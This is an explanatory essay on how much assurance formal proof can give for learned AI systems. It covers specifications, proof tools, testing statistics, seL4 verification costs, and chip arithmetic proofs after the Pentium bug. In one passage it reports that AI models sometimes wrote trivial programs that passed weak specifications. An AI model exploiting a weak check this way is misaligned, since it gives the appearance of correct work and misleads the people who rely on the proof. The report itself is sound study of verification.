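# How Much Assurance Formal Proof Could Realistically Buy for Learned AI Systems

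## What a formal proof establishes, and how a learned system differs from a program

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets a precise specification. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, and engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic code and computer chips, where a single mistake can be expensive or dangerous. Its advantage over testing is that a proof holds for every input the specification covers, including those nobody thought to try.

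Machine learning produces an AI system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the system does well on examples. No engineer writes down how the system should respond to each input, which makes it an awkward subject for formal proof. Some researchers still hope to prove things about its behaviour. Others regard that as a dead end and would use proof only on the ordinary software around the learned part. The dispute is hard to follow unless it is clear exactly what a proof establishes.

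*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a paper on bringing proof to everyday programming, gives the general form of a correctness theorem: a program P, running in an environment E, has a property φ. The property φ is the specification, and E contains the developer's assumptions about P's surroundings, such as how the libraries it calls behave and what the files it reads contain. If a library behaves differently in practice, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't guarantee that P has φ when it actually runs.

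### Writing the specification

A specification is a precise statement in logic of what a system must or must not do. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI models that write formally verified programs, distinguishes it from documentation, which describes the same intent in ordinary language. For a single function, the specification gives the types of the input and output, the preconditions (what the function may assume about its input) and the postconditions (what must be true of its output). The computer checks the program against these conditions, never against the documentation.

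The usual example is a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. Gernot Heiser, who helped develop the verified operating-system kernel seL4, works through it in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude. Below, A is the input, R is the output, and n is the length of A.

The obvious condition is that R is in order, meaning that each number is at least as large as the one before it. The empty list meets this condition, so R must also have n entries. A function that ignores A and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 now passes for every input. Requiring every number in R to occur in A excludes that function, but still admits one that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. This result is in order, has three entries and contains only numbers from the input, but a 0 has replaced a 1. Requiring each number to occur exactly as many times in R as in A excludes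 this function too, because it makes R a rearrangement of A. Any list of whole numbers has exactly one rearrangement that is in order, so only correct sorting passes. The conditions on length and membership are now redundant, and the finished specification requires only that R is in order and is a rearrangement of A.

Order, length and membership are not enough to specify sorting, even if the numbers in A are all different. Given 3, 1, 2, a function that returns 1, 1, 1 meets all three conditions, because "in order" allows equal neighbours. Heiser, an expert, mistakenly remarks that these conditions would be enough when the numbers differ, in a post that is partly about incomplete specifications. In the same post he declines to write the last condition formally because he expects to get it wrong.

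Even the two-clause version assumes that ≤ is a total order on the data, which means among other things that for any two values at least one is ≤ the other. *Djinnlang* (2026), a design for a language in which the programmer writes the specification and an AI model writes the code, also defines sorting through rearrangements, and it requires the model to show that ≤ is a total order. Whole numbers meet this requirement, but floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions, include a value called NaN ("not a number") for which every such comparison is false. A list of two or more entries that includes a NaN therefore has no ordered rearrangement.

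People often find weak specifications when they look for them. Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand a sample of programs that AI models had written and proved correct. The proof checker had accepted every program, but roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. When a weak specification allowed a trivial program, the models sometimes wrote one. Many of these specifications came from automatic translation, so a careful team writing them by hand should do better.

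Useful specifications can be short. The Lean team (2026), in slides about their proof software, show a theorem that a version of the compression library zlib gives back the original data when it decompresses what it compressed, for any data up to a stated maximum size. The theorem takes a few lines to write, and this property is probably what users of the library care about most. But they also want smaller files, and a compressor that returned its input unchanged would still satisfy the theorem.

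### From specification to checked proof

A finite proof can cover infinitely many lists because it follows the way the program builds its answer. Insertion sort, for example, removes the first number x from a list, sorts the rest, and inserts x where it belongs. To insert x into an ordered list, the program compares x with the first entry h. If x ≤ h, it puts x in front; otherwise it keeps h in front and inserts x into the rest of the list.

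The proof needs one lemma, that inserting x into an ordered list gives an ordered list with the same entries plus x. If the list is empty, the result is x alone. If the list has first entry h and x ≤ h, the claim is immediate. Otherwise h ≤ x, because the order is total. Since h is also no larger than anything behind it, h can stay in front, and the lemma for the shorter remaining list finishes the argument. The empty list is already sorted, and sorting any longer list reduces to sorting a shorter one, so the result holds for every length.

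Two kinds of tool let a computer check such reasoning. One is a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. People or AI models write a proof in it step by step, and the program checks each step mechanically. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians also use Lean for their own theorems, rewriting published arguments as code.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides, without step-by-step guidance, whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true. To prove a property, one gives the solver the property's negation. Suppose a program returns the larger of x and y by the rule "if x < y, return y; otherwise return x", and the requirement is that the result is never less than x. The solver searches for values that violate this requirement. A violation in the first branch would need both x < y and y < x, and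 a violation in the second would need x < x. No numbers satisfy either condition, so the requirement holds for all x and y. If the rule had violated the requirement, the solver would have returned values of x and y for which it fails.

Solvers are convenient, but they may run out of time on harder formulas without an answer. The Lean team also recall that minor edits to the code could break proofs of whole programs made with the solver Z3. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, went on to start Lean in 2013.

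With either tool, a proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything it assumes is correct: the proof checker, the model of the hardware, the specification, and often the compiler. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, adds the match between the formal description and the deployed system. If any of these is wrong, even a valid proof may provide no assurance.

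Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presents, as a practical joke, a bogus proof that fits in a screenshot and that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploits a function that extracts pieces of text. By the function's logical definition, a one-byte piece taken at an extremely distant position is empty, but the compiled version returned the entire text. Lean has an option that admits the results of compiled code into proofs, so both answers could be proved, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs, was not at fault. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and the list for this one had an extra entry for the compiled code, which showed that the proof trusted the compiler.

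Kernels fail as well, though less often. The Lean team (2026) reported in its July 28 release notes a kernel bug that let a malicious program pass off any statement as a theorem. Someone had already published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that got past both the kernel and an independently written checker (Openwall, 2026). More independent checkers will make such failures rarer, but they cannot help if the theorem was the wrong one to prove. Lean's manual warns that even its strictest check is meaningful only if the theorem statement is correct.

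### Proof compared with testing

Testing gives a different kind of evidence, a statistical bound on how often a system fails. Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently at random from the same source as real use. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they do all pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 0.05, which is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

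*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real use of this arithmetic. The operator of a nuclear reactor wanted to show that its software-based shutdown system failed at most 1 in 1,000 times it was needed. At 99% confidence, this takes 4,603 failure-free trials. All parties agreed that the operator's simulator could generate representative emergencies and that they could tell whether the system had responded correctly to each one. A target of 1 in 1,000 was enough only because the reactor had other protections, including a simple backup that used no software.

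Testing is impractical for stricter targets. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that may fail with probability one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, roughly the standard for flight-critical aircraft software. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so observing a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with ten thousand copies. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives a requirement on the order of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for autonomous systems in safety-critical roles. By the same 3/n reasoning, demonstrating that rate would take 300 million failure-free hours, equivalent to 34,000 cars driving day and night for a year on unchanged software.

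The bound also depends on the inputs continuing to come from the same source, and an attacker deliberately breaks that condition. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. If it fails on only one of them, random testing will almost certainly miss the fault and give an estimated failure rate close to zero, but someone who knows the bad input can trigger the failure every time. A proof that the program is correct must cover every input, including that one, so it cannot be completed until the fault is fixed.

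A test runs the real program on the real machine, so it can expose a wrong assumption in the trusted base that no proof would reveal.

### What a trained network consists of

A trained neural network consists of a fairly short inference program and millions to trillions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. The program does arithmetic in layers. A basic layer takes a list of numbers x and computes σ(Wx + b), where W is a table and b a list of learned numbers, and σ is a simple function such as "replace negative values with zero". The output of one layer is the input to the next. Language models use some more elaborate steps, but these are also mostly matrix arithmetic.

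The inference program has a good specification, namely this arithmetic, with a stated allowance for rounding. Proving that the code meets it is ordinary program verification, though it is laborious when engineers have tuned the code for speed. But the theorem would hold for any weights, and whatever the system learned is in the weights. If W and b were filled with random numbers, the network would produce gibberish and the proof would still be valid.

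Learned behaviour usually has no specification to prove it against. Labelled training examples, which practitioners sometimes treat as a specification, define the right answer for only finitely many inputs, so a lookup table that returned nonsense for every other input would satisfy them. Sifakis, who shared a Turing Award for work on automated verification, uses the term "technical system" for one in which a mathematical relation between inputs and outputs defines correctness. Some learned systems qualify, such as a controller that receives a measured distance and returns a speed command. A language model does not, because whether "Paris" correctly answers a question about the capital of France depends on what the words mean and on facts about the world. Whether an answer is fair or appropriate also depends on who is judging.

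Sifakis also holds that we lack adequate mathematical models of how neural networks behave, which seems only half right. The formula for the layers, with the weights filled in, is a complete mathematical description of the network, but it is hard to reason with. The proof about insertion sort was short because a programmer had put each branch there for a reason, and the proof could follow those reasons one at a time. Weights set by training come with no such reasons for a proof to follow.

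Testing also provides less assurance for learned systems. For ordinary code, testers can measure which statements and branches their tests have exercised. Sifakis finds no comparable measure for learned systems, because activating every artificial neuron does not come close to covering the situations that matter for safety. Success on hard tests does not guarantee success on easier ones either, so an autonomous vehicle that gets through a complicated intersection may still fail in a simpler scenario.

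### Five things one might prove something about

"Proving an AI system safe" can refer to at least five different objects. Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its payroll.

1. The software and hardware around the model. One might prove that the operating system never lets the agent's process read files outside one directory. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, names isolation, access controls and limits on copying data out as candidates for proof. These are ordinary programs with ordinary specifications, and the theorem holds whatever the model outputs, so nobody needs to understand the network. An agent with legitimate authority to pay salaries can still pay the wrong ones.

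2. The inference program. Here the theorem is that the code computes the intended layer arithmetic, for every possible set of weights.

3. The network's input-output behaviour. This is a claim about one particular set of weights, and retraining the network calls for a new proof. The standard example is local robustness: the network's answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given input. If the agent reads scanned timesheets, one could try to prove that no slight change in the brightness of the pixels turns a given 3 into an 8.

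4. A single output. One can leave the network unproved and check what it produces. If the agent writes a sorting function, the two-clause specification applies to it exactly as it would to a person's work. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a general scheme in which the recipient fixes a policy, the agent supplies an action together with a certificate, and a checker validates the certificate without repeating the agent's computation. The next action needs its own certificate.

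5. The effects in the world. The company wants every employee to receive the right pay and nobody to come to harm. A proof of that needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and it needs "harm" written in logic. The research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI aims at proofs of this kind.

A proof about one of these objects does not carry over to the others. The payroll agent could run in a perfectly isolated process, on a correct inference program, and issue a payment order with a valid certificate that the order touches only the salary table. If the specification doesn't mention who currently works at the company, the money could still go to someone who left in March. This difference between what a specification requires and what people want to happen is called the specification gap, and in the sorting example, adding one condition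 closed it.

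## What landmark verified software cost

Sorting has a two-clause specification and a proof that takes a few sentences. Operating systems, compilers and cryptographic libraries are far larger, and few projects have proved such programs correct. Records from those projects show how much work the proofs took when people wrote them by hand. This matters for AI systems because much of the software around a model is of the same kind.

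The best-documented project is seL4, an operating system kernel. Its developers, at the Australian research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales, finished proving it correct in July 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning it does as little as possible. It separates programs' memory, decides which program runs next, passes messages between programs and controls what each may access. Everything else, including device drivers, runs outside it. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, gives the kernel's size in 2009 as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and left out the code that starts the machine.

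### From abstract specification to machine code

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes four versions of the kernel, from a short logical description down to the machine code. Each later version refines the one before it, which means it can do only what the less detailed version allows.

The abstract specification, at the top, is 4,900 lines of Isabelle that state what each request to the kernel does but not how. For example, when the kernel chooses which program runs next, this specification originally allowed any program that was ready to run. The executable specification, below it, is 13,000 lines that fix the data structures and algorithms, including the rule for choosing the next program. The team wrote it as a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translated it into Isabelle automatically. To prove that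 the executable specification refines the abstract one, they had to show, among other things, that the rule always picks a program that is ready to run.

The team then rewrote the prototype by hand in C for speed, and gave a formal meaning to the subset of C they used so that Isabelle could reason about it. Automatic tools, including SMT solvers, check that the compiled machine code matches that meaning, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The proofs still depend on the assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware being correct.

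Refinement carries through the whole chain, so if the abstract specification never lets a program change memory it has no right to change, neither does the machine code. Some later proofs therefore took much less work. The team proved this memory property, called integrity, in 7.4 person-months by working only with the abstract specification. They estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

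Proving confidentiality, the property that one program cannot learn another's secrets, took 40.7 person-months. Refinement does not automatically preserve this property, because code can meet a specification that allows several outcomes and still leak a secret by using it to choose among them. The team had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs to match, which took 18.5 of those person-months.

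Most of the original effort went into invariants, which are statements that must hold before and after every kernel operation. The team needed more than 150 of them. One invariant, for example, is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. In the proof connecting the abstract and executable specifications, invariants took 80% of the effort, and showing that the two specifications correspond took the other 20%.

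### Which seL4 figures to use

Published accounts give the length of the proof as either 165,000 or 200,000 lines. The smaller figure covers the proof from the abstract to the executable specification (about 110,000 lines) and from there to the C code (55,000). The larger also includes a general framework, libraries and some tool-generated proofs. Trustworthy Systems incorrectly describes all 200,000 lines as manually written.

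The effort figures range from 11 to 25 person-years, again because they cover different things. Klein and colleagues divide a total of 20.5 person-years into 9 for reusable tools and libraries, 0.5 for writing the specifications, and 11 for the proofs. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives 25, which includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. The right figure is therefore 11 for proving this kernel with existing tools, and 20.5 for a team that must also build the tools. Both are rough estimates, because the team kept weekly records only for some later work, such as the security proofs.

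Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, of which 2 went to the Haskell prototype (including design, documentation and testing) and about two months to the C code. The figure of 4 person-years sometimes given instead comes from SLOCCount, a program that uses line counts to estimate how much effort conventional development would take. Pistachio, another kernel in the same family, took about 6 person-years, according to its developers.

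These numbers give seL4's verification burden, the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it. If the tools already exist, the burden is 11 / 2.2 = 5. If the team also has to build them, it is 20.5 / 2.2 = 9.3. Adding the security proofs (4.1 person-years) and the link to machine code (2) to the 11 gives 17.1 / 2.2, or nearly 8. Dividing 20 by 4 also gives 5, but that compares the full research effort with the effort of writing a hypothetical kernel, and the agreement with 11 / 2.2 is a coincidence.

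The 2.2 person-years probably understate the effort needed to build a working kernel. Testing and everyday use had turned up 16 defects in the C code before serious work began on its proof. The proof exposed another 144, many of them serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. A conventional team would have had to find at least some of these by testing, and would have counted that work as development. Dividing the 11 person-years of proof by SLOCCount's 4 person-years of development gives a burden of only 2.75, although SLOCCount's figure is only an estimate from a formula.

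Klein and colleagues, who had developed the method, forecast that a kernel similar to seL4 would need 6 person-years of proof and 2 of development, a ratio of 3 to 1. Heiser was less hopeful on his blog, microkerneldude, in 2025, before the AI-written proofs of 2026. He did not expect anyone to verify a system really like seL4 at a much lower cost any time soon.

Dollar figures are harder to compare because they also depend on what a person-year costs. Klein and colleagues give $362 per line for all 22.7 person-years of development and proof, which implies about $139,000 per person-year. Four years earlier, Klein had given slightly less than $350 per line for 12 person-years of proof alone, which implies roughly $250,000 per person-year. The two prices per line are similar even though the first covers almost twice as much work. At the earlier rate per person-year, all 22.7 person-years would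 cost about $650 per line.

Even at $650 per line, verification cost less than the conventional route to high assurance. The industry's rule of thumb was $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. That level does not require a proof about the code. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, since certification mostly concerns security properties and involves work besides verification.

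Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, put the cost of proof at about five times that of good conventional engineering for embedded systems. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, are more optimistic. They expect a repeat of the seL4 work to cost around $200 per line, which they consider comparable to low-assurance software of a similar kind. Some of them worked for General Dynamics, which was selling systems built on such kernels.

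### Other verified systems

CertiKOS is a kernel from Yale University that can run on several processors at once. SeKVM is a version of KVM, the part of Linux that lets several operating systems share one machine, and its proof covers a small core. Both proofs are written in Rocq. Ironclad Apps, from Microsoft Research, is a set of secure applications written in Dafny, a language whose tools use an SMT solver for most of the proof. EverCrypt is a cryptographic library from Project Everest, a collaboration on verified software for secure web connections. It includes an earlier verified library, HACL*. CompCert is a C compiler with a Rocq proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does.

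The line counts below for CertiKOS, SeKVM and Ironclad are Heiser's. The dollar figures for systems other than seL4 come from a 2023 talk by Gligor, Perrig and Basin, *Determining an Economic Value of High Assurance for Commodity Software Security*. For CompCert, *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, by Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues, reports shares of the source text. A dash means the source in that row gives no figure.

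| System | Code (thousand lines) | Specification (thousand lines) | Proof (thousand lines) | Effort (person-years) | Dollars per line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.7 | 4.9 | 165 | 2.2 to write; 11 to prove, or 20.5 with tools | 362, including writing and tools | Klein and colleagues; microkerneldude |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | – | – | microkerneldude |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | – | – | microkerneldude |
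| Ironclad Apps | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | – | 128 | microkerneldude; Gligor and colleagues |
| A kernel for separating input and output | – | – | – | – | 225 | Gligor and colleagues |
| EverCrypt | – | – | – | – | 40 | Gligor and colleagues |
| CompCert | 24% of the text, with the language definitions | – | 44% of the text | – | – | Blanchette and colleagues |

Differences in accounting explain much of the apparent fall in cost that Gligor and colleagues present as dramatic, from $362 for seL4 in 2013 to $40 for EverCrypt in 2020. The seL4 figure includes 9 person-years spent on reusable tools. Its developers estimated that a second kernel would cost $127, about the same as Ironclad's $128. The $225 figure for the input-output kernel assumes $300,000 per person-year, and would be about $104 at the rate used for seL4's $362.

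EverCrypt's $40 is harder to explain away, but cryptographic routines are unusually well suited to proof. Each one computes a mathematical function defined by a published standard and interacts little with the routines around it. The cost of such code may therefore be of little use in estimating the cost of a kernel.

The difference matters for Gligor and colleagues' proposal to verify only the small, security-critical parts of large commercial programs. They estimate that recovering from three security breaches costs a company $8.7 million. That sum would pay to verify three components of 72,500 lines each at $40 per line, but only about 24,000 lines in total at $362 per line.

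### The proof-to-code ratio

Researchers often compare projects by the proof-to-code ratio, which is lines of proof divided by lines of verified code. On his blog, microkerneldude, Heiser reproduces a table from a peer-reviewed paper that he doesn't name. It lists ratios of 20 for seL4, 15 for CertiKOS, 7 for SeKVM and 5 for Ironclad, which would suggest that verification had become about four times more efficient. Heiser calls the ratio meaningless, mainly because, as in the sorting example, each condition added to the specification makes the proof longer while the code stays the same.

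seL4's own history supports him. In 2009 the ratio was 19. By 2017, according to *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, the seL4 proofs had grown to over 600,000 lines for a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C, a ratio of about 60. Some of the new proofs concerned components outside the kernel, but the team had also proved much more about the kernel itself. If the ratio measured efficiency, they would have done better to stop in 2009.

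The ratio also depends on how the developers wrote the program. CompCert has less than twice as much proof as compiler and language definitions (44% of the text against 24%). Its developers wrote most of the compiler in Rocq's language, where a program is already a mathematical function, so they did not have to connect the proof to separate C code full of pointers.

Heiser would compare the lengths of the specifications instead. seL4's is three and a half times as long as CertiKOS's, though seL4 has only a third more code. As one of seL4's developers, he has an interest in rejecting a measure that makes it look expensive, but his objection is sound. He thinks dividing proof length by specification length is not much better, because the two do not grow in proportion.

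### How proof grows with the specification

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas from large Isabelle projects, including four parts of the seL4 work. They measured the size of each lemma's statement by counting the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly, and the size of its proof by counting lines, including those for every other lemma it uses from the same project. Within each project, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. Earlier work by the same group, which Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* summarises, had found that effort is proportional to proof size. Together, the two results imply that effort also grows roughly with the square of statement size.

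The fit was uneven at first. Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, reports it as R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the proof of confidentiality in seL4, R² was only 0.15. Many of its lemmas mentioned large definitions that their proofs never used, which inflated the size of the statements. After the researchers discounted unused definitions, R² ranged from 0.69 to 0.94 across the six projects. However, researchers can tell which definitions a proof uses only after the proof is written, so the corrected measure is better at explaining the effort past proofs took than at predicting the effort new ones will take.

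Matichuk gives a simple reason for the quadratic growth. Proving n properties over k lines of code takes something like n × k lines of proof, and a larger system usually has both more properties and more code. Suppose a kernel has 10 operations and 10 invariants. Every operation must preserve every invariant, so there are 100 things to prove. With 20 of each, there are 400. Two separate kernels of the original size would need only 200, because the operations of one cannot break the invariants of the other.

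Under the same quadratic scaling, doubling seL4's specification from 4,900 to 9,800 lines would quadruple its proof from 165,000 lines to about 660,000. Two independent modules with 4,900 lines of specification each would need only about 330,000 lines of proof in total. At the seL4 team's rate of about 15,000 lines of proof per person-year, the two modules would take 22 person-years instead of 44. More generally, dividing a specification of size S into k equal, independent modules reduces the size of the proof by a factor of k, since k × (S/k)² = S²/k.

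Real modules are seldom independent, so each needs extra specification to state what it assumes about the others. If this makes both modules' specifications 20% longer, their proofs total 475,000 lines. If it makes them 41% longer, the proofs total 660,000 lines, which eliminates the saving even without counting the proof that the modules work together.

A tightly connected system therefore gains little from division, and Heiser thinks seL4 is such a system. He half-jokingly defines a microkernel as what remains of a kernel after its developers have removed everything easy. In seL4, for example, deleting an object is safe only if no reference to it survives anywhere in the system, so the proof about deletion depends on invariants about every part of the kernel that can hold a reference. Klein expects application programs to be better targets because they usually have cleaner internal boundaries.

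The square law rests on few projects. Blanchette and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library that then held 215 Isabelle developments. The law fitted well (R² above 0.7) for only about 50 of them, mostly in software verification. Even among those, the number that multiplies the square ranged from 0.07 to 21, so a formula fitted to one project can be far off for another. The studies also count definitions, whereas the calculation for seL4 uses lines of specification. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* notes that the link between the two needed further work, so the 660,000 figure is only illustrative.

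Comparisons between systems are even weaker evidence. Heiser has usable figures for only six, two of them anonymous. The ratio of proof size to the square of specification size is about 20% higher for SeKVM than for seL4, which agrees with the law, but CertiKOS's ratio is seven times seL4's. This may be because CertiKOS supports several processors, and the order in which they act adds cases to a proof without necessarily adding lines to the specification. Ironclad's ratio is about 40% of seL4's, probably because an SMT solver automated much of the proof. Heiser doubts that such automation can handle a specification as complex as seL4's.

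### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program, so the team has to repair the proof whenever a kernel change breaks it. They rerun all the proofs automatically after each change, which shows them what needs repair. By 2014 they were maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications this way.

Klein and colleagues report how long several changes to the kernel took. Small optimisations took a day to write and two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined existing ones also took a day to write, and adjusting the proof took less than a quarter of a person-month. Changes that affected many parts of the kernel took far more work. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months of development and 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof, about 32% of the time the team had previously spent on verification.

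That last change enlarged the Haskell prototype by 37%. If specification and code grow together, as they do in seL4, the square law would predict about 88% more proof, but the recorded figure was 32%. The earlier total probably included time spent learning and building tools, which makes the comparison imperfect, but the gap is another reason not to take the law too literally.

The amount of code affected is an even poorer guide to proof effort when a change alters existing behaviour. The team added single-use permissions that let a program reply to a message it had received. This changed less than 5% of the code, but the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort. The kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled conditions. Now it did so while passing messages, which broke several invariants that the rest of the kernel relied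 on. A redesign of the scheduler, which decides what runs next, needed one new invariant and took nine person-months to prove.

The proof also saved time, because once it was complete, the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code. Such bugs are a frequent reason for changing most software.

Effort totals don't capture the full burden of verification, because the seL4 team postponed or abandoned changes that would have taken a lot of work to prove. In 2014 the fastest version of seL4 could pass a message in 188 processor cycles, but the verified version needed 227. The team also accepted response times to hardware interrupts that were about ten times longer than seemed achievable. Shortening them would have meant letting the kernel pause partway through more of its operations, and each new pausing point would have needed its own invariants.

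## What chip makers have proved about hardware

Software companies can usually patch a bug after release, but a chip maker may have to replace the chip. In 1994, a fault in the Pentium processor's division circuit cost Intel $475 million. Chip makers have since made formal proof a routine part of designing arithmetic circuits. Their experience is relevant to AI because neural networks do mostly arithmetic.

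### The Pentium division bug

The Pentium used a version of long division in base 4. At each step, the circuit chose one digit q of the answer, subtracted q times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplied what was left by 4. Each digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. A negative digit could correct an earlier one that was slightly too large, so a rough estimate was enough to choose each digit. If r is the remainder divided by the divisor, each step replaces r with 4(r − q).

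The method works only if r stays between −8/3 and 8/3. Suppose r is 2.5. Choosing q = 2 gives 4 × (2.5 − 2) = 2, which is within the limits. Choosing q = 0 gives 10. The largest available digit is 2, so the next step gives at least 32, and no later digits can bring r back within the limits. The bound on r is an invariant, like the statements that the seL4 team had to prove about every kernel operation.

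The Pentium looked up each quotient digit q in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor. In *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff reconstructs this table from the pattern of transistors on the chip and finds that 16 entries held 0 instead of 2. Eleven of them were harmless because no calculation could reach them.

The circuit chose q from an estimate of the remainder that could be slightly too low, so the designers had to lower some of the boundaries in the table by 1/8. According to Shirriff, they also lowered the upper limit of the region for q = 2, which should have stayed where it was. Intel said instead that a script had failed to copy some entries into the circuit, but the missing entries fit the mathematical mistake better. The Pentium had a built-in test that used a checksum to confirm that the table held the intended values, but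 the test could not detect this bug because the intended values were wrong.

A division reached a bad entry only after several unlikely steps in a row, so only about 1 in 9 billion random divisions went wrong. Testers would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing an error. The mathematician Thomas Nicely came across the bug while working with prime numbers, when his Pentium gave the wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441.

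Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, suggested it could happen every few days. IBM had assumed that users often divide slightly truncated numbers, which are much more likely to trigger the bug. Shirriff considers that assumption contrived and mostly agrees with Intel. The fault was fully understood, but the two companies' estimates differed by a factor of millions because they assumed different inputs. A proof that division is correct for all inputs doesn't depend on which numbers users divide.

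Intel has concentrated on proofs about arithmetic circuits ever since, according to slides by Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), two of its engineers. Its competitor AMD was developing the K5 processor when the Pentium bug became public, and commissioned a proof of the K5's division program before manufacturing began.

### An exact rule for every result

Floating-point arithmetic already had a specification when this work began. A floating-point number has a limited number of digits, so most exact results do not fit. The IEEE 754 standard, published in 1985, requires the processor to return the exact result rounded to fit. With three decimal digits, for example, 2/3 becomes 0.667 when rounded to the nearest number and 0.666 when rounded towards zero.

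In *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication*, Russinoff writes the requirement for division as v = rnd(a/b, rc, pc), where v is the computed result, rc is the rounding rule and pc is the precision. This single equation covers every pair of ordinary floating-point numbers with b ≠ 0.

Square roots needed more care. AMD's proofs used ACL2, a theorem prover that has rational numbers but no irrational ones, so Russinoff could not write √b directly. He proved instead that if l² ≤ b ≤ h² for non-negative rational numbers l and h, the computed root lies between the rounded values of l and h. This leaves only one possible answer, because l and h can always be chosen to round to the same number as √b, either by setting both equal to √b if it is rational or by choosing them close enough to it if it is irrational.

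### The proofs at AMD and Intel

*A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1998) describes the K5 proof. To divide p by d, the program looks up an approximation x to 1/d in a table, then improves it by replacing x with x(2 − xd). If x is (1 − e)/d, where e is the relative error, the new value is (1 − e)(1 + e)/d, or (1 − e²)/d, so each repetition squares the error. The table's error is at most 3/512, and without rounding, two repetitions would reduce that to about 1 in 850 million. The program rounds at each step, but the team proved that the final error is still below 2⁻²⁸, about 1 in 270 million. The program uses this approximation to calculate the quotient in four pieces, which it adds together and rounds.

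ACL2 checked the table by evaluating its entries, which took about a hundredth of a second. The equivalent check on the Pentium's table would have revealed the missing entries, because it compares the table with what the mathematics requires. The whole K5 proof took nine weeks, and only Moore worked on it full time.

The proof did not cover all of the K5's behaviour. Moore and colleagues used the same model of the rounding circuit in the program and in the specification, and did not prove that this model follows IEEE 754. They checked infinities, signed zeros and "not a number" values by exhaustive testing.

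For a later AMD processor, the K7, engineers built division and square root directly into the circuits. Russinoff's early attempts to prove the design correct exposed two flaws that about 80 million tests had missed. The finished proof needed about 3,000 lemmas. Its model of the hardware came from a C program used for early testing, so a discrepancy between that program and the circuit could have gone unnoticed. Russinoff's *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover* explains how AMD later closed this gap with a tool that translates the hardware description itself into ACL2. His *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider* presents the verification of a later AMD divider that used the same family of algorithms as the Pentium's.

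At Intel, John Harrison worked on Itanium, a processor that leaves division and square roots to software. His *Formal verification of IA-64 division algorithms* reports proofs of all the division algorithms Intel recommended for it. During this work he noticed that an important theorem in the field assumed more than it needed to, which allowed Intel to design faster algorithms. He also verified functions such as sine. For these, his *Floating-point verification* describes proofs that the error stays within a stated bound, which is a weaker requirement than correct rounding but an equally precise one.

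### Simulating every input at once

Proofs like these need an expert for each algorithm, and a processor has thousands of internal operations. Intel verifies most of them by symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator sets each input wire to 0 or 1 and calculates the output, while a symbolic simulator puts a variable on each input wire, so every other wire carries a formula.

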